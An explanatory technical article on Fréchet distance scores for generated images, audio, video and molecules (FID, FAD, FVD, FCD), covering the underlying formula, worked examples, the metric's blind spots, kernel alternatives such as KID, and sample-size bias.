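# Fréchet distances for generated audio, video and molecules (FAD, FVD and FCD)

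## How generated data are scored against real data

In machine learning, a Fréchet distance measures how far a set of generated items is from a set of real ones. Researchers use it to evaluate generative models, which are programs that produce new data resembling their training data. The best-known version, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), scores image generators. The Fréchet Audio Distance (FAD), Fréchet Video Distance (FVD) and Fréchet ChemNet Distance (FCD) apply the same calculation to sound, video and molecules, respectively. In each case, a neural network turns every item into a list of numbers, and the score measures how much the statistics of the generated lists differ from those of the real lists. A lower score means the two sets are more alike.

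### Why developers compare whole sets

A developer can check a speech recogniser's transcript word by word against what the speaker said, but a new face drawn by a model has no single correct version to check against. The same is true of video, since even a given clip can continue in many plausible ways. Two older video scores, the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) and the structural similarity index (SSIM), compare each generated frame with the true frame. *Towards Accurate Generative Models of Video* (Unterthiner, Marinier and colleagues, 2018) points out that neither score applies to a model that makes videos from random noise alone, because there is no true frame.

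Even when a correct answer exists, scoring an output by its closeness to that answer can mislead. Kilgour, Zuluaga and colleagues (2018), in *Fréchet Audio Distance*, were working on music enhancement, which means cleaning up an amateur recording to sound like a studio one. The usual scores compare the cleaned signal with the studio original, and the team noticed that these scores penalised outputs that differed from the original even when they sounded more like studio recordings. In one comparison, they sped clips up, slowed them down or shifted their pitch. Every such change, slight or severe, gave a cosine distance of 1 between the altered signal and the original, the value for uncorrelated signals.

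One way to score a generator without an answer key is to measure the likelihood, which is the probability the model assigns to real data. For many generators, nobody can compute it exactly. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) object in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, the paper that introduced FID, that the estimates also depend heavily on assumptions about noise and that single samples can dominate them. Likelihood is also an unreliable guide to quality. Borji (2021) notes in *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* that a model can have a high likelihood but produce poor images, or a low likelihood but produce good ones.

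People can judge generated images by eye, but they bring their own biases and can review only so many while a model is still in development. Some fields also require expertise. For generated X-rays, Borji recommends asking doctors rather than crowd workers. People are much better at judging one picture than at judging whether a large collection covers the variety of the real world.

Scoring generated items one at a time does not measure how varied they are. Chemists often write a molecule as a string of characters in a notation called SMILES, and a common test for molecule generators measures the share of output strings that describe a chemically valid molecule. Preuer, Renz and colleagues (2018), in *Fréchet ChemNet Distance*, observe that a trivial rule-based program can maximise this share by writing only strings such as "CC" (ethane) and "CCC" (propane), even though the resulting set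 is worthless. Generators can develop a milder form of this problem, called mode collapse, in which they repeatedly produce a few kinds of output.

The Inception Score, which FID was designed to improve on, is calculated over the whole set of generated images. It is high when an image classifier assigns each image confidently to a few classes and the images as a group spread over many classes. However, it doesn't use any real images. Borji notes that a model that memorises one example per class gets a high Inception Score.

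### The recipe

A Fréchet distance compares a set of items from the generator under test with a reference set of real data, which represents what the generator should produce. The items do not have to be paired, and the sets can differ in size.

An encoder is a trained neural network that turns an item into a fixed-length list of numbers, called the item's embedding. Most encoders in this field began as classifiers. The developer discards the classifier's output and uses the activations of a layer near the end as the embedding, on the assumption that a network that can tell dogs from aeroplanes must compute something about a picture's content. Raw pixels would work badly as embeddings because shifting a photograph slightly sideways changes nearly every pixel value but hardly changes the picture.

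Two statistics then summarise each set of embeddings. The mean is the average embedding, position by position. The covariance is a square table that records how much each position varies across the set and how each pair of positions rises and falls together. Suppose an encoder produced just two numbers, one that grew with the amount of grass in a picture and one that grew with the amount of cow. The mean would give the typical quantity of grass and of cow, and the covariance would show whether the cows tend to be on the grass. A generator that put the right number of cows in living rooms could match the real mean exactly and still get the covariance wrong. (Positions in real embeddings seldom have such tidy meanings.)

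Heusel and colleagues computed FID as follows:

1. They passed all the training images through Inception-v3, a network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 object classes of the ImageNet collection, and kept the 2,048 numbers from its last pooling layer.
2. They generated 50,000 images with the model under test and encoded them in the same way.
3. They computed the mean and covariance of each set of embeddings. A mean and a covariance together fix one Gaussian, the many-dimensional version of the bell curve, so this step amounts to fitting a Gaussian to each set.
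4. They computed the Fréchet distance between the two Gaussians, a single number that combines the gap between the means with the mismatch between the covariances.

The third step relies on the fact that two distributions are the same exactly when every function in a rich enough family has the same average under both. Heusel and colleagues used polynomials of the embedding as their family and, "for practical reasons", stopped at the second degree, which leaves only the mean and covariance to compare. They chose the Gaussian because it has the greatest entropy of all distributions with a given mean and covariance; loosely, using it adds the fewest assumptions beyond those two facts. This justifies using a Gaussian when only the mean and covariance are known, but it isn't evidence that real embeddings are Gaussian. Two sets of embeddings can get a perfect score if they have the same mean and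 covariance but differ in other ways.

To check that FID behaved sensibly, the team damaged celebrity portraits by increasing amounts with noise, blur, black rectangles, swirls and scattered black and white pixels. FID rose with each increase in damage, whereas the Inception Score fluctuated, stayed flat or in the worst case moved the wrong way. In the most telling test, the team left the portraits undamaged but replaced a quarter, then half, then three quarters of them with ordinary ImageNet photographs, and FID rose again. Every picture in the mixture was a real photograph, so judging the realism of each one separately would not have shown that the set was a poor sample of portraits.

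A Fréchet distance scores a set of generated samples as a whole, so it cannot identify a bad item or show whether a particular continuation follows from a particular opening clip. Unterthiner and colleagues acknowledge that PSNR and SSIM still have an advantage for the second task.

Published scores are squared distances, despite the name. Preuer and colleagues report the squared value for FCD, following the FID paper, and the formulas for FAD and FVD are squared too. A drop in score from 40 to 10 therefore means that the distance has halved. Squared distances also don't add up like ordinary distances. If three sets lie in a line, each one unit from the next, the two neighbouring pairs score 1 each and the outer pair scores 4.

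The best possible score is zero, and there is no fixed upper limit. The scale depends on the encoder, and a score is meaningful only when compared with others that use the same encoder and reference set. For example, an FID of 57.5 was the better of two results that Heusel and colleagues obtained when they trained one kind of generator on photographs of bedrooms, whereas an FCD of 58.76 was the worst score in a comparison by Preuer and colleagues, obtained by a crude rule-based system.

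### From images to sound, video and molecules

Steps 2 to 4 of FID don't depend on images, so anyone with an encoder for another kind of data can use them unchanged. FID's inventors, who introduced it in June 2017, treated it as a tool only for images. In the same paper they also trained a text generator, which they evaluated by counting short character sequences instead.

Preuer and colleagues published FCD, the version for molecules, in March 2018 from the same university in Linz, Austria, where FID originated. Researchers at Google followed with FVD and FAD in December 2018, and the FAD paper already cites FVD. Thomas Unterthiner is an author of the FID, FCD and FVD papers, and did the FVD work as an intern at Google Brain. He and his colleagues acknowledge that the makers of vid2vid, a video model, had already evaluated it with a similar adaptation of FID. The FVD paper added a general-purpose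 score and a large study of how it behaves.

| | FID | FAD | FVD | FCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | Inception-v3 | VGGish | I3D | ChemNet |
| What it was trained on | ImageNet photographs, 1,000 object classes | Sound from YouTube videos, over 3,000 classes | Kinetics-400, YouTube clips of human actions | Results of about 6,000 biological assays |
| Layer used | Last pooling layer | Layer before the final classification layer | Final layer (logits) | Second LSTM layer, after the whole string |
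| Embedding size | 2,048 | 128 | 400 | 512 |
| Form of input | One image | One second of sound, as 96 time steps × 64 frequency bands | A sequence of colour frames | A SMILES string, one character at a time |
| Original purpose | Scoring image generators | Scoring music enhancement | Scoring video generators | Scoring molecule generators for drug design |

People now use FAD to score music and sound generators, but Kilgour and colleagues developed it to test whether a cleaned-up recording sounded like studio music. Their reference set, which they call the background, was therefore a large body of clean music. They describe FAD as "reference-free" because it can score a clip without that clip's clean original, though it still needs a reference set.

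FAD also differs from the others in what counts as an item. VGGish accepts only one second of sound at a time, so Kilgour and colleagues cut each clip into one-second windows that start every half second. A five-second clip contributes nine embeddings, which resemble one another because the windows overlap.

FVD compares videos using the logits of I3D, a network that takes in a stretch of video at once and was trained to recognise actions, a task that requires information about both appearance and motion. The logits are the raw scores for the 400 action classes, before they are converted to probabilities. Unterthiner and colleagues chose them over the pooling layer because, in tests with distorted videos, the logits were among the features that best tracked the amount of distortion. They also tried running Inception on each frame and averaging the results, but this was generally worse at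 detecting disturbances in time, such as frames in the wrong order.

ChemNet receives a molecule as a SMILES string in which each character is encoded as a row of zeros with a single one. It contains an LSTM, a type of network that processes a sequence step by step and carries a running state, and FCD uses the state that remains after the last character. Preuer and colleagues do not give the length of this state in their paper, but the network they released produces 512 numbers. They chose a layer near the end but before the output because ChemNet's input is purely chemical and its output, a set of predicted biological activities, is purely biological. The layers in between should carry some of both kinds of information, which both matter for drug design.

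### Two distances named after Fréchet

"Fréchet distance" can mean either of two quantities named after the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet. One is a distance between curves, from his 1906 doctoral thesis, and the other is a distance between probability distributions, from a 1957 paper. Anyone who looks up the term is likely to find the distance between curves. In *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances*, Wu (2026) traces the history of both and shows that FID takes its name from the 1957 work.

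The usual picture of the curve distance is a person walking a dog. The person follows one curve and the dog another; each may change speed, and neither may turn back. The curve distance is the length of the shortest leash that lets both get from start to finish. In symbols, for curves $P$ and $Q$,

$$\delta(P,Q)=\inf_{\alpha,\beta}\ \max_{t}\ \|P(\alpha(t))-Q(\beta(t))\|,$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe how the two walkers pace themselves.

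The Fréchet distance between two distributions is found by pairing their members to make the average squared gap within pairs as small as possible, then taking the square root of that average. Unlike the Fréchet distance between curves, it does not depend on the order of points. Mathematicians also call it the 2-Wasserstein distance, and Wu remarks that naming FID after Wasserstein would have been just as natural.

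An example from Wu shows how different the Fréchet distance between curves is from the Fréchet distance between distributions. One population is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the other consists of the square roots of such numbers, which cluster towards 1. If each population's values are listed from smallest to largest and traced as a path, both paths run from 0 to 1 without turning back. A dog and its owner could walk them side by side, so the curve distance is zero. The distributions differ, however, and the squared distance between them is 1/30.

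"Fréchet distance" is also the name of a distance between curves, and the shared name has caused at least one error about FCD. *Combinatorial Complex Score-based Diffusion Modelling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (Carrel, 2023), a master's thesis at Imperial College London, defines FCD as a measure of similarity between two single molecules, found by moving along both molecular graphs from a "start node" to an "end node". This adapts the distance between curves to molecules. FCD compares sets of molecules and needs a covariance for each set, which cannot be estimated from a single molecule. The thesis's definition also fails for a ring such as benzene, which has no start or end. The error is in the definition, and the standard FCD software still computes the distance between sets. *Advancing Generative Model Evaluation* (2024), which is about images, also gives the definition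 for curves in its section on evaluation, where a reader would expect a distance between sets of images.

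## The distance between two Gaussians

The squared 2-Wasserstein distance between two distributions $P$ and $Q$ is the smallest average squared gap that any pairing of their members allows. In symbols,

$$W_2^2(P,Q)=\min_{X\sim P,\;Y\sim Q}\ \mathbb{E}\,\|X-Y\|^2 .$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average. Each pairing is also a plan for moving one cloud of points onto the other, and the formula gives the average squared distance a point moves under the plan that makes this average smallest.

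For clouds of arbitrary shape in hundreds of dimensions, the cheapest plan is hard to find. For two Gaussians there is an exact formula, which Dowson and Landau published in 1982. FID, FAD, FVD and FCD all use it:

$$\mathrm{FD}=\|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2+\operatorname{Tr}\Sigma_r+\operatorname{Tr}\Sigma_g-2\operatorname{Tr}\sqrt{S\,\Sigma_g\,S},\qquad S=\sqrt{\Sigma_r}.$$

The reference Gaussian has mean $\mu_r$ and covariance $\Sigma_r$, and the generated one has mean $\mu_g$ and covariance $\Sigma_g$. The trace, $\operatorname{Tr}$, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and the square root of a matrix is the matrix that, multiplied by itself, gives the original. Some papers, including the one by Unterthiner and colleagues, write $\sqrt{\Sigma_r\Sigma_g}$ in the last term, which has the same trace as the square root used here.

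The first term, the mean term, is the squared distance between the two average embeddings. The three traces together make up the covariance term, which is easiest to understand when each embedding is a single number. The cheapest plan then keeps the points in order, sending the lowest to the lowest and the highest to the highest. For two Gaussians, that means sliding the whole cloud to its new mean and stretching or squeezing it to its new width. If $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma_g$ are the standard deviations, the average squared move is

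$$(\mu_r-\mu_g)^2+(\sigma_r-\sigma_g)^2 .$$

For longer embeddings whose positions are uncorrelated, this formula applies to each position separately, and the results add up.

### A worked example

In a two-dimensional example, the reference embeddings have mean (0, 0) and variances 1 and 4, the generated embeddings have mean (1, 0) and variances 1 and 1, and the two coordinates are uncorrelated in both sets.

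The mean term is $1^2+0^2=1$. The standard deviations are 1 and 2 in the reference set and 1 and 1 in the generated set, so the covariance term is $(1-1)^2+(2-1)^2=1$. The Fréchet distance is the sum of the two terms, $1+1=2$. The trace formula gives the same covariance term, $(1+4)+(1+1)-2(1+2)=1$.

This generator's average output is off in the first position, and its outputs are too alike in the second. You cannot identify these two faults from the total, because a generator with the right spread and a mean off by $\sqrt2$ would also score 2.

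The Fréchet distance also depends on the correlations between the encoder's numbers. Suppose the imaginary encoder's numbers for grass and cow both have mean 0 and variance 1 in the real and the generated pictures. Their correlation is 0.6 in the real pictures, because cows tend to stand on grass, and −0.6 in the generated ones. The Fréchet distance is then 0.8, all of it from the covariance term, even though each number taken alone matches.

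Multiplying every embedding in both sets by 10 multiplies the score by 100, although only the units have changed. In the first example, the gap between the means becomes 10, and the standard deviations become 10 and 20 in one set and 10 and 10 in the other, so the score rises from 2 to $10^2+10^2=200$. Encoders have no common unit, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with others from the same encoder. Chen (2026), in *What FID Hides*, compared two sets of real photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. The distance was 2.5 with Inception embeddings and 76.5 with embeddings from DINO, a network that learned from images without labels. Chen had reduced both kinds of embedding to 128 numbers, so their length does not explain the difference.

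Units also matter within a single encoder. A position whose values are ten times larger than its neighbour's counts a hundred times as much for the same relative error, whether or not it reflects anything a person would notice.

### How lost variety raises the score

A generator that produces the right average output but too little variety pays through the covariance term. If it keeps the reference mean and shrinks every deviation from that mean to a fraction $c$ of its proper size, the score is

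$$(1-c)^2\,\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma_r),$$

where $\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma_r)$ is the total variance of the reference embeddings. In the worked example the total variance is 5. A generator whose every output had the average embedding would score 5, one with half the proper spread would score 1.25, and one with nine tenths of it would score only 0.05. Severe collapse is therefore expensive, while a mild loss of variety costs almost nothing.

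Chen's tests on real generators show how much FID can rise when variety is lost. StyleGAN2-ADA makes portraits from random numbers, and its users can truncate those numbers, pulling them towards their average to get more typical but less varied faces. Chen compared 5,000 truncated portraits with 5,000 untruncated ones. FID was 5.97 without truncation, 6.97 with a little, 22.13 with more, and 57.89 at the strongest setting. Over the same range, a measure of how much of the reference variety the portraits covered fell from 0.75 to 0.22, while a measure of how many portraits looked typical of the reference rose from 0.82 to 0.96, so someone judging the portraits one by one might well have preferred the set with the worst FID.

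At the mild end, the small penalty can vanish in the noise. When Chen took 2,500 real embeddings and shrank their spread by a tenth, FID against another 2,500 real ones was 19.43, slightly better than the 19.50 for embeddings left alone. (Why two real sets score nearly 20 is a matter of sample size.)

The formula squares the difference between standard deviations, so a spread that is 20% too wide adds as much to the distance as one that is 20% too narrow. A developer who sees the score rise therefore cannot tell from it whether the generator has become repetitive or erratic.

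### What the Gaussian fit leaves out

The formula is exact for Gaussians. For other distributions, it gives the distance between two Gaussians with the same means and covariances, which can differ greatly from the distance between the distributions themselves.

Suppose half of the generated embeddings equal −1 and half equal +1, and the reference embeddings follow a standard normal distribution. Both sets have mean 0 and variance 1, so the Fréchet distance is zero, even though the generated set has no values near 0, where the reference density peaks. The true squared 2-Wasserstein distance, found by moving every negative reference value to −1 and every positive one to +1, is about 0.40.

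Chen gives a short proof that for every distribution with some spread, there is a different distribution with the same mean and covariance. If the original is not Gaussian, the Gaussian with that mean and covariance is an example. If it is Gaussian, an example is the distribution that lies one standard deviation from the mean along each of the Gaussian's main axes, with a separate fair coin flip choosing the direction on each axis.

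If the embeddings are not Gaussian, a Fréchet distance can be too low but never too high. Under any pairing of two sets, the average squared gap depends only on the two means, the two covariances and how paired points vary together. The closed formula gives the smallest average possible for the given means and covariances. Sampling error aside, a high score therefore means that the embeddings differ, but a low score doesn't guarantee that they agree.

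*Rethinking FID* (Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this failure by comparing a round two-dimensional reference Gaussian with a mixture of four Gaussians. The four start exactly on top of the reference and then move apart, each shrinking so that the mixture's overall mean and covariance stay fixed. After the mixture has separated into four clumps, the Fréchet distance is still 0.0.

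Chen did the same thing with pictures, starting with 512 images of random noise and adjusting their pixels until the mean and covariance of their Inception embeddings approached those of a set of ImageNet photographs. The resulting images still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, while 512 real photographs that Chen had held back scored 58.6 against the same reference. When Chen repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10, the noise scored 31.1 and the photographs scored 76.0.

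Chen's result shows that garbage pictures can score well, but not that generators usually produce them. Chen optimised the images directly against the same reference set used to score them, and a model trained in the ordinary way has no particular reason to produce garbage pictures with matching moments. The risk grows when developers tune a model to lower its FID, since they are then optimising for the same target, only more slowly.

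### How far real embeddings are from Gaussian

No encoder produces exactly Gaussian embeddings. Inception's are not Gaussian because its layers replace negative values with zero (ReLU) before the pooling layer averages them. Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues (2018), in *Demystifying MMD GANs*, note that the embeddings are therefore never negative and that typically about 2% of their components are exactly zero. A Gaussian variable can be negative and almost never equals exactly zero. The histograms in *TREND* (2021) show the expected sharp cut-off on the left at zero. *Evaluating generative networks using Gaussian mixtures of image features* (2021) plots a randomly chosen feature from each of four image classifiers, including Inception, and none looks Gaussian.

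Jayasumana and colleagues also argue that Inception's training task makes a Gaussian unlikely. The network's last layer accurately sorts embeddings into 1,000 classes with a linear rule, so the embeddings of different classes must lie in different places. They would probably form something like a thousand clumps rather than a single bell curve. The researchers ran three standard tests of normality on the Inception embeddings of 30,000 photographs from COCO, a collection of captioned everyday scenes. All three rejected the Gaussian with p-values of practically zero. The embeddings of CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, failed as well.

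Video embeddings also fail tests of normality. In *Beyond FVD*, Luo, Favero and colleagues (2024) ran the same three tests on I3D embeddings from 11 video datasets, with clips of 16, 32 and 128 frames, and rejected normality every time. A control sample from a 100-dimensional Gaussian passed. Embeddings from two newer video encoders, VideoMAE and V-JEPA, gave similar results to I3D.

These p-values don't measure how far the embeddings are from Gaussian, and with thousands of samples a normality test will reject even a slight departure. If real and generated embeddings are non-Gaussian in the same way, comparing their means and covariances may still rank generators correctly. The comparison fails to detect differences that change neither statistic. Unterthiner and colleagues conceded in the FVD paper that a Gaussian seldom describes the underlying data accurately, but called it "a reasonable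 approximation" in a suitable embedding space. The tests show that the fit is not exact, but whether it is good enough depends on which differences between real and generated data occur in practice. A normality test on real data cannot show which ones do.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

Some researchers avoid the Gaussian altogether and use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It needs a kernel, a function $k(a,b)$ that scores how similar two embeddings are. The squared MMD compares the average similarity within each set with the average similarity across the sets:

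$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}\,k(x,x')+\mathbb{E}\,k(y,y')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,y),$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are independent draws from one distribution, and $y$ and $y'$ from the other. If the distributions are the same, all three averages are equal and the result is zero. With $m$ embeddings in one set and $n$ in the other, the usual estimate is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2=\frac{\sum_{i\neq j}k(x_i,x_j)}{m(m-1)}+\frac{\sum_{i\neq j}k(y_i,y_j)}{n(n-1)}-\frac{2\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,y_j)}{mn}.$$

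The first two sums leave out each item's comparison with itself, which would inflate the similarity within each set. This makes the estimate unbiased, so over many repeated samples it averages to the true value, however small the samples are. A single estimate can be slightly negative.

Bińkowski and colleagues applied MMD to Inception embeddings with a cubic polynomial kernel,

$$k(a,b)=\left(\tfrac{1}{d}\,a^{\top}b+1\right)^3,$$

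where $d$ is the length of the embedding, and called the result the Kernel Inception Distance (KID). Multiplying out the cube shows what it compares. With $t=a^\top b/d$, the kernel is $1+3t+3t^2+t^3$. The constant cancels between the sets. The term in $t$ compares their means, the term in $t^2$ compares the average products of pairs of positions, and the term in $t^3$ compares the average products of triples, which carry the skewness.

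With a cubic kernel, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can be positive even when the Fréchet distance is zero. Suppose a fifth of the generated embeddings equal 2 and the rest equal −½. Their mean is 0 and their variance is 1, so their Fréchet distance to a standard normal is zero. But their average cube is 1.5, compared with 0 for the normal, so the squared MMD is $1.5^2=2.25$.

The cubic kernel, however, compares only the first three moments. The set split between −1 and +1 shares these with a standard normal, so its MMD with this kernel is again zero. Chen's noise pictures also had an estimated KID no higher than that of the real photographs. In another experiment, Chen altered real CIFAR-10 embeddings in eight ways, each to a mild and a severe degree, and counted how often each score ranked the severe version as worse. Each set had 200 embeddings, and random guessing would be right half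 the time.

| Change to the embeddings | FID ranked correctly | KID ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Mean shifted | 98% | 100% |
| Linear dependence between positions altered | 100% | 100% |
| Points moved off the region that real embeddings occupy | 100% | 100% |
| Spread reduced | 27% | 64% |
| Nonlinear dependence altered* | 45% | 61% |
| Skewness added* | 50% | 61% |
| Heaviness of tails altered* | 52% | 48% |
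| Cloud split into two clumps* | 55% | 59% |

*Chen restored the original mean and covariance after making the change.

On the four starred changes, FID does no better than chance, as expected from the mathematics. KID does only a little better, even for skewness, which its kernel compares in principle. The signal in the triples is apparently too faint with 200 items in 128 dimensions. For reduced spread, FID does worse than chance, because shrinking a small sample also shrinks its sampling noise.

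A Gaussian kernel, $k(a,b)=\exp(-\|a-b\|^2/2\sigma^2)$, removes the blind spot in theory, since the MMD it gives is zero only when the two distributions are identical. It doesn't assume that the data are Gaussian. Jayasumana and colleagues use this kernel with CLIP embeddings, and in their experiment with the four clumps the MMD rose steadily while the Fréchet distance stayed at zero. But the user has to choose the bandwidth $\sigma$, which sets how close two embeddings must be to count as similar. For the set split between −1 and +1, the squared MMD to a standard normal is about 0.044 with a bandwidth of 1. With a bandwidth of 10 it is less than a hundred-millionth, too small to detect in any realistic sample. Jayasumana and colleagues set theirs to 10, which suits the scale of their embeddings, and report that changing it made little difference to the overall trends. They also multiply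 the result by 1,000 to make it easier to read.

MMD with a polynomial kernel also depends on the kernel's scaling, degree and added constant. Unterthiner and colleagues, who tried MMD for video alongside FVD, left out the division by $d$. This changes the balance between the terms, because multiplying all embeddings by 10 multiplies the part that comes from the means by 100 and the part that comes from triples by a million. Luo and colleagues use degree 2 without the added constant, so their kernel is $(a^\top b)^2$, which compares only average products of pairs. If every embedding in one set equals +1 and the other set is split evenly between −1 and +1, this MMD is zero, though the means differ and the Fréchet distance is 2. Such a coincidence is unlikely among real embeddings with over a thousand positions, but it shows that MMD can miss differences between distributions even though it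 is often said to make no assumption about them.

MMD is useful in practice mostly because its estimate is unbiased. *Retrieval-Seeded Diffusion for Semantic Flow Models* (2026) reports KID alongside FID for this reason, averaging KID over 100 random subsets of 1,000 generated and 1,000 reference images, and treats only KID as comparable across sample sizes. MMD compares every item with every other, so its computation time grows with the square of the sample size, and Bińkowski and colleagues advise averaging several small estimates. The computation time for a Fréchet distance grows with the cube of the embedding length, which makes FID slower than KID at 2,048 numbers per image.

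### Splitting the distance by direction

Like the Fréchet distance, MMD is a single number that doesn't show what is wrong with a generator. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (Lee and Kim, 2026) divides the Fréchet distance into directional Fréchet distances, one for each direction in the embedding space.

They start from the cheapest plan for moving the reference Gaussian onto the generated one. In one dimension the plan was to slide and stretch, and in many dimensions it has the same form:

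$$T(x)=\mu_g+A\,(x-\mu_r),\qquad A=S^{-1}\sqrt{S\,\Sigma_g\,S}\;S^{-1}.$$

Here $S$ is again the square root of $\Sigma_r$, and the matrix $A$ does the job that the ratio $\sigma_g/\sigma_r$ does for a single number. A reference point $x$ moves to $T(x)$, so its displacement is $x-T(x)$, and the Fréchet distance is the average squared length of these displacements. Lee and Kim collect them in a matrix,

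$$M=\mathbb{E}\left[(x-T(x))(x-T(x))^{\top}\right],$$

and define the distance along a direction $w$ of length 1 as

$$\mathrm{FD}(w)=w^{\top}Mw=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(w^{\top}(x-T(x))\right)^2\right].$$

This is the average squared displacement along $w$. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared length of a displacement equals the sum of its squared components along any full set of mutually perpendicular directions. This remains true after averaging over all points, so the average squared displacements along those directions sum to the total.

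In the worked example, $T$ adds 1 to the first number and halves the second, so the displacement is $(-1,\ x_2/2)$. The first component has an average square of 1, which comes from the shift in the mean. The second has an average square of $4/4=1$, which comes from the loss of spread. The two contribute equally to the total of 2.

The choice of axes is free, and Lee and Kim use the eigenvectors of $M$. The first eigenvector is the direction that accounts for the most distance, the second accounts for the most of what remains, and so on. If a few directions account for most of the distance, a researcher can try to find out what they represent.

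$\mathrm{FD}(w)$ can be large even when the two sets look the same along $w$. In the example with grass and cows, each of the two positions has the same mean and variance in both sets, but each contributes 0.4 to the total of 0.8 because points have to move along both axes to reverse the correlation. Lee and Kim therefore check the means and spreads along each direction separately.

Their main image example uses a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps. More steps make the calculation more accurate. They generated an image for each of 30,000 COCO captions with Stable Diffusion 1.5, using between 15 and 50 steps. The extra steps raised the average rating from ImageReward, a model trained to predict which images people prefer. They also raised FID, which is usually taken to mean that the images got worse.

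At 50 steps, FID was 14.6, and one of the 2,048 directions accounted for 24% of it. The next two accounted for 3.8% and 2.5%. To interpret the first direction, Lee and Kim listed 24 photographic concepts, such as brightness and crowd density, and used CLIP to find the COCO photographs that fitted each concept best and worst. They took the difference between the two groups' average Inception embeddings as the concept's direction. The leading direction most closely matched simplicity of composition, which ranges from cluttered scenes with many objects to a single clean subject.

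They then held the directions fixed and measured how much each contributed to FID as the number of steps grew. The leading direction accounted for about two thirds of the rise in FID. More steps moved the average generated image further towards simple compositions and away from the busy everyday scenes in COCO. The images scored higher on ImageReward, but FID rose because it measures only likeness to COCO.

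The "two thirds" figure is calculated correctly, but it is a share of the net rise. The contributions of the first 440 or so directions add up to 1.62 times that rise, and small decreases along the remaining directions bring the total back down. The leading direction's name is less certain. This direction is almost exactly the line between the two means (their cosine similarity is 0.99), so it contains everything that separates the average generated image from the average COCO photograph. When Lee and Kim measured a composition direction built from the photographs without reference to $M$, it accounted for about two fifths of the rise. One result supports the name: the leading direction also matched simple composition best when they repeated the analysis with DINOv2, a newer version of DINO, in place of Inception.

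Lee and Kim applied the same method to FVD and to a Fréchet distance for proteins. They also repeated the image experiment with five other reference sets. More steps moved the average generated image in a broadly similar direction each time, but FID rose with Flickr and ImageNet photographs as the reference, stayed nearly flat with a collection of images chosen for their looks, and fell with two sets of face portraits.

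## How the number of samples changes the score

Two samples of the same data should have a Fréchet distance of zero, but they almost never do. In *What FID Hides*, two real sets scored nearly 20. Nobody knows the true mean and covariance of a source, so developers estimate them from a limited number of items. The distance is built from squares, so estimation errors in either direction count as a gap. They raise the average score instead of cancelling out, and this systematic excess is called the sample-size bias.

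### How large the bias is

Suppose two sets of $N$ embeddings are drawn from the same Gaussian, and each embedding has $d$ uncorrelated numbers with variance 1 (an identity covariance). The true distance is zero, so any nonzero score is error.

In each position, the average of $N$ items has variance $1/N$, so the difference between two such averages has variance $2/N$. The mean term adds up the squared differences over all $d$ positions, so it is $2d/N$ on average.

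For the covariance term, write each estimated covariance as $I+H$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $H$ holds the errors. If $N$ is much larger than $d$, the errors are small. Since $\sqrt{1+h}\approx 1+h/2$, the squared difference between two standard deviations is then about a quarter of the squared difference between the variances. The same holds for whole matrices close to the identity, so the covariance term is about a quarter of the sum of the squared entries of $H_1-H_2$. Each of the $d$ diagonal entries of $H$ has variance $2/N$, and each of the $d(d-1)$ others has variance $1/N$, which makes $d(d+1)/N$ per set and twice that for the difference. A quarter of this is $d(d+1)/(2N)$. Altogether,

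$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{FD}]\approx\frac{2d}{N}+\frac{d(d+1)}{2N}.$$

*Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses the case where the reference mean and covariance are known exactly and only the generated set is a sample. Both terms are then half as large.

With $d=128$ and $N=5{,}000$, the two-sample bias is about 1.7. The means contribute only 0.05 of that, because a mean has 128 numbers to estimate and a covariance has 8,256. The table applies the formula to the embedding sizes of the four standard encoders.

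| Embedding size | Bias at N = 5,000 | Bias at N = 50,000 | N at which the bias is 1% of total variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 (VGGish) | 1.7 | 0.17 | about 6,700 |
| 400 (I3D) | 16 | 1.6 | about 20,000 |
| 512 (ChemNet) | 26 | 2.6 | about 26,000 |
| 2,048 (Inception) | N too close to d | 42 | about 103,000 |

These figures illustrate only that the bias falls in proportion to $1/N$ and grows roughly with the square of the embedding length. They are not predictions for real data, because real embeddings have unequal variances. When a few directions carry most of the variance, the bias is smaller than when the same total variance is spread equally across all directions.

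### Fewer items than dimensions

The approximation breaks down when $N$ is close to or below $d$. Around their mean, $N$ embeddings span at most $N-1$ directions, so a covariance fitted to them has zero variance in all the others. Unterthiner and colleagues used 256 videos with 400-dimensional embeddings on BAIR, a collection of short videos of a robot arm pushing objects. The fitted covariance therefore had rank at most 255, leaving at least 145 directions with zero variance.

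The software still returns a score, because the formula needs square roots of the covariances but not their inverses. But it treats each empty direction as if the generator produced no variety there. In the identity-covariance example with an exactly known reference, 145 empty directions would add 145 to the score of a perfect generator, when the total variance is only 400. The other 255 directions also increase the score, because the sample's total variance is about right but is spread over fewer directions, so their variance is too high on average.

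When $N$ is below $d$, the bias also stops growing in proportion to $1/N$. If $T$ is the total variance, the mean term averages $T/N$ and the covariance term averages at most $2T$, so very small samples give scores that are high but bounded on average.

### Tests in the founding papers

Preuer and colleagues measured FCD between samples of real molecules and a reference set of 200,000 real molecules, drawing five samples at each of six sizes. If a sample of $N$ molecules contributes $K/N$ to the score and the reference set contributes $K/200{,}000$, then setting $K$ to 2,050 matches the score at 5,000 molecules, and the scores at the other sizes can be used to check this rule.

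| Molecules in the sample | Measured FCD | FCD expected from the 1/N rule |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 76.46 | 410 |
| 50 | 31.86 | 41 |
| 500 | 4.41 | 4.1 |
| 5,000 | 0.42 | 0.42 (fitted) |
| 50,000 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 300,000 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

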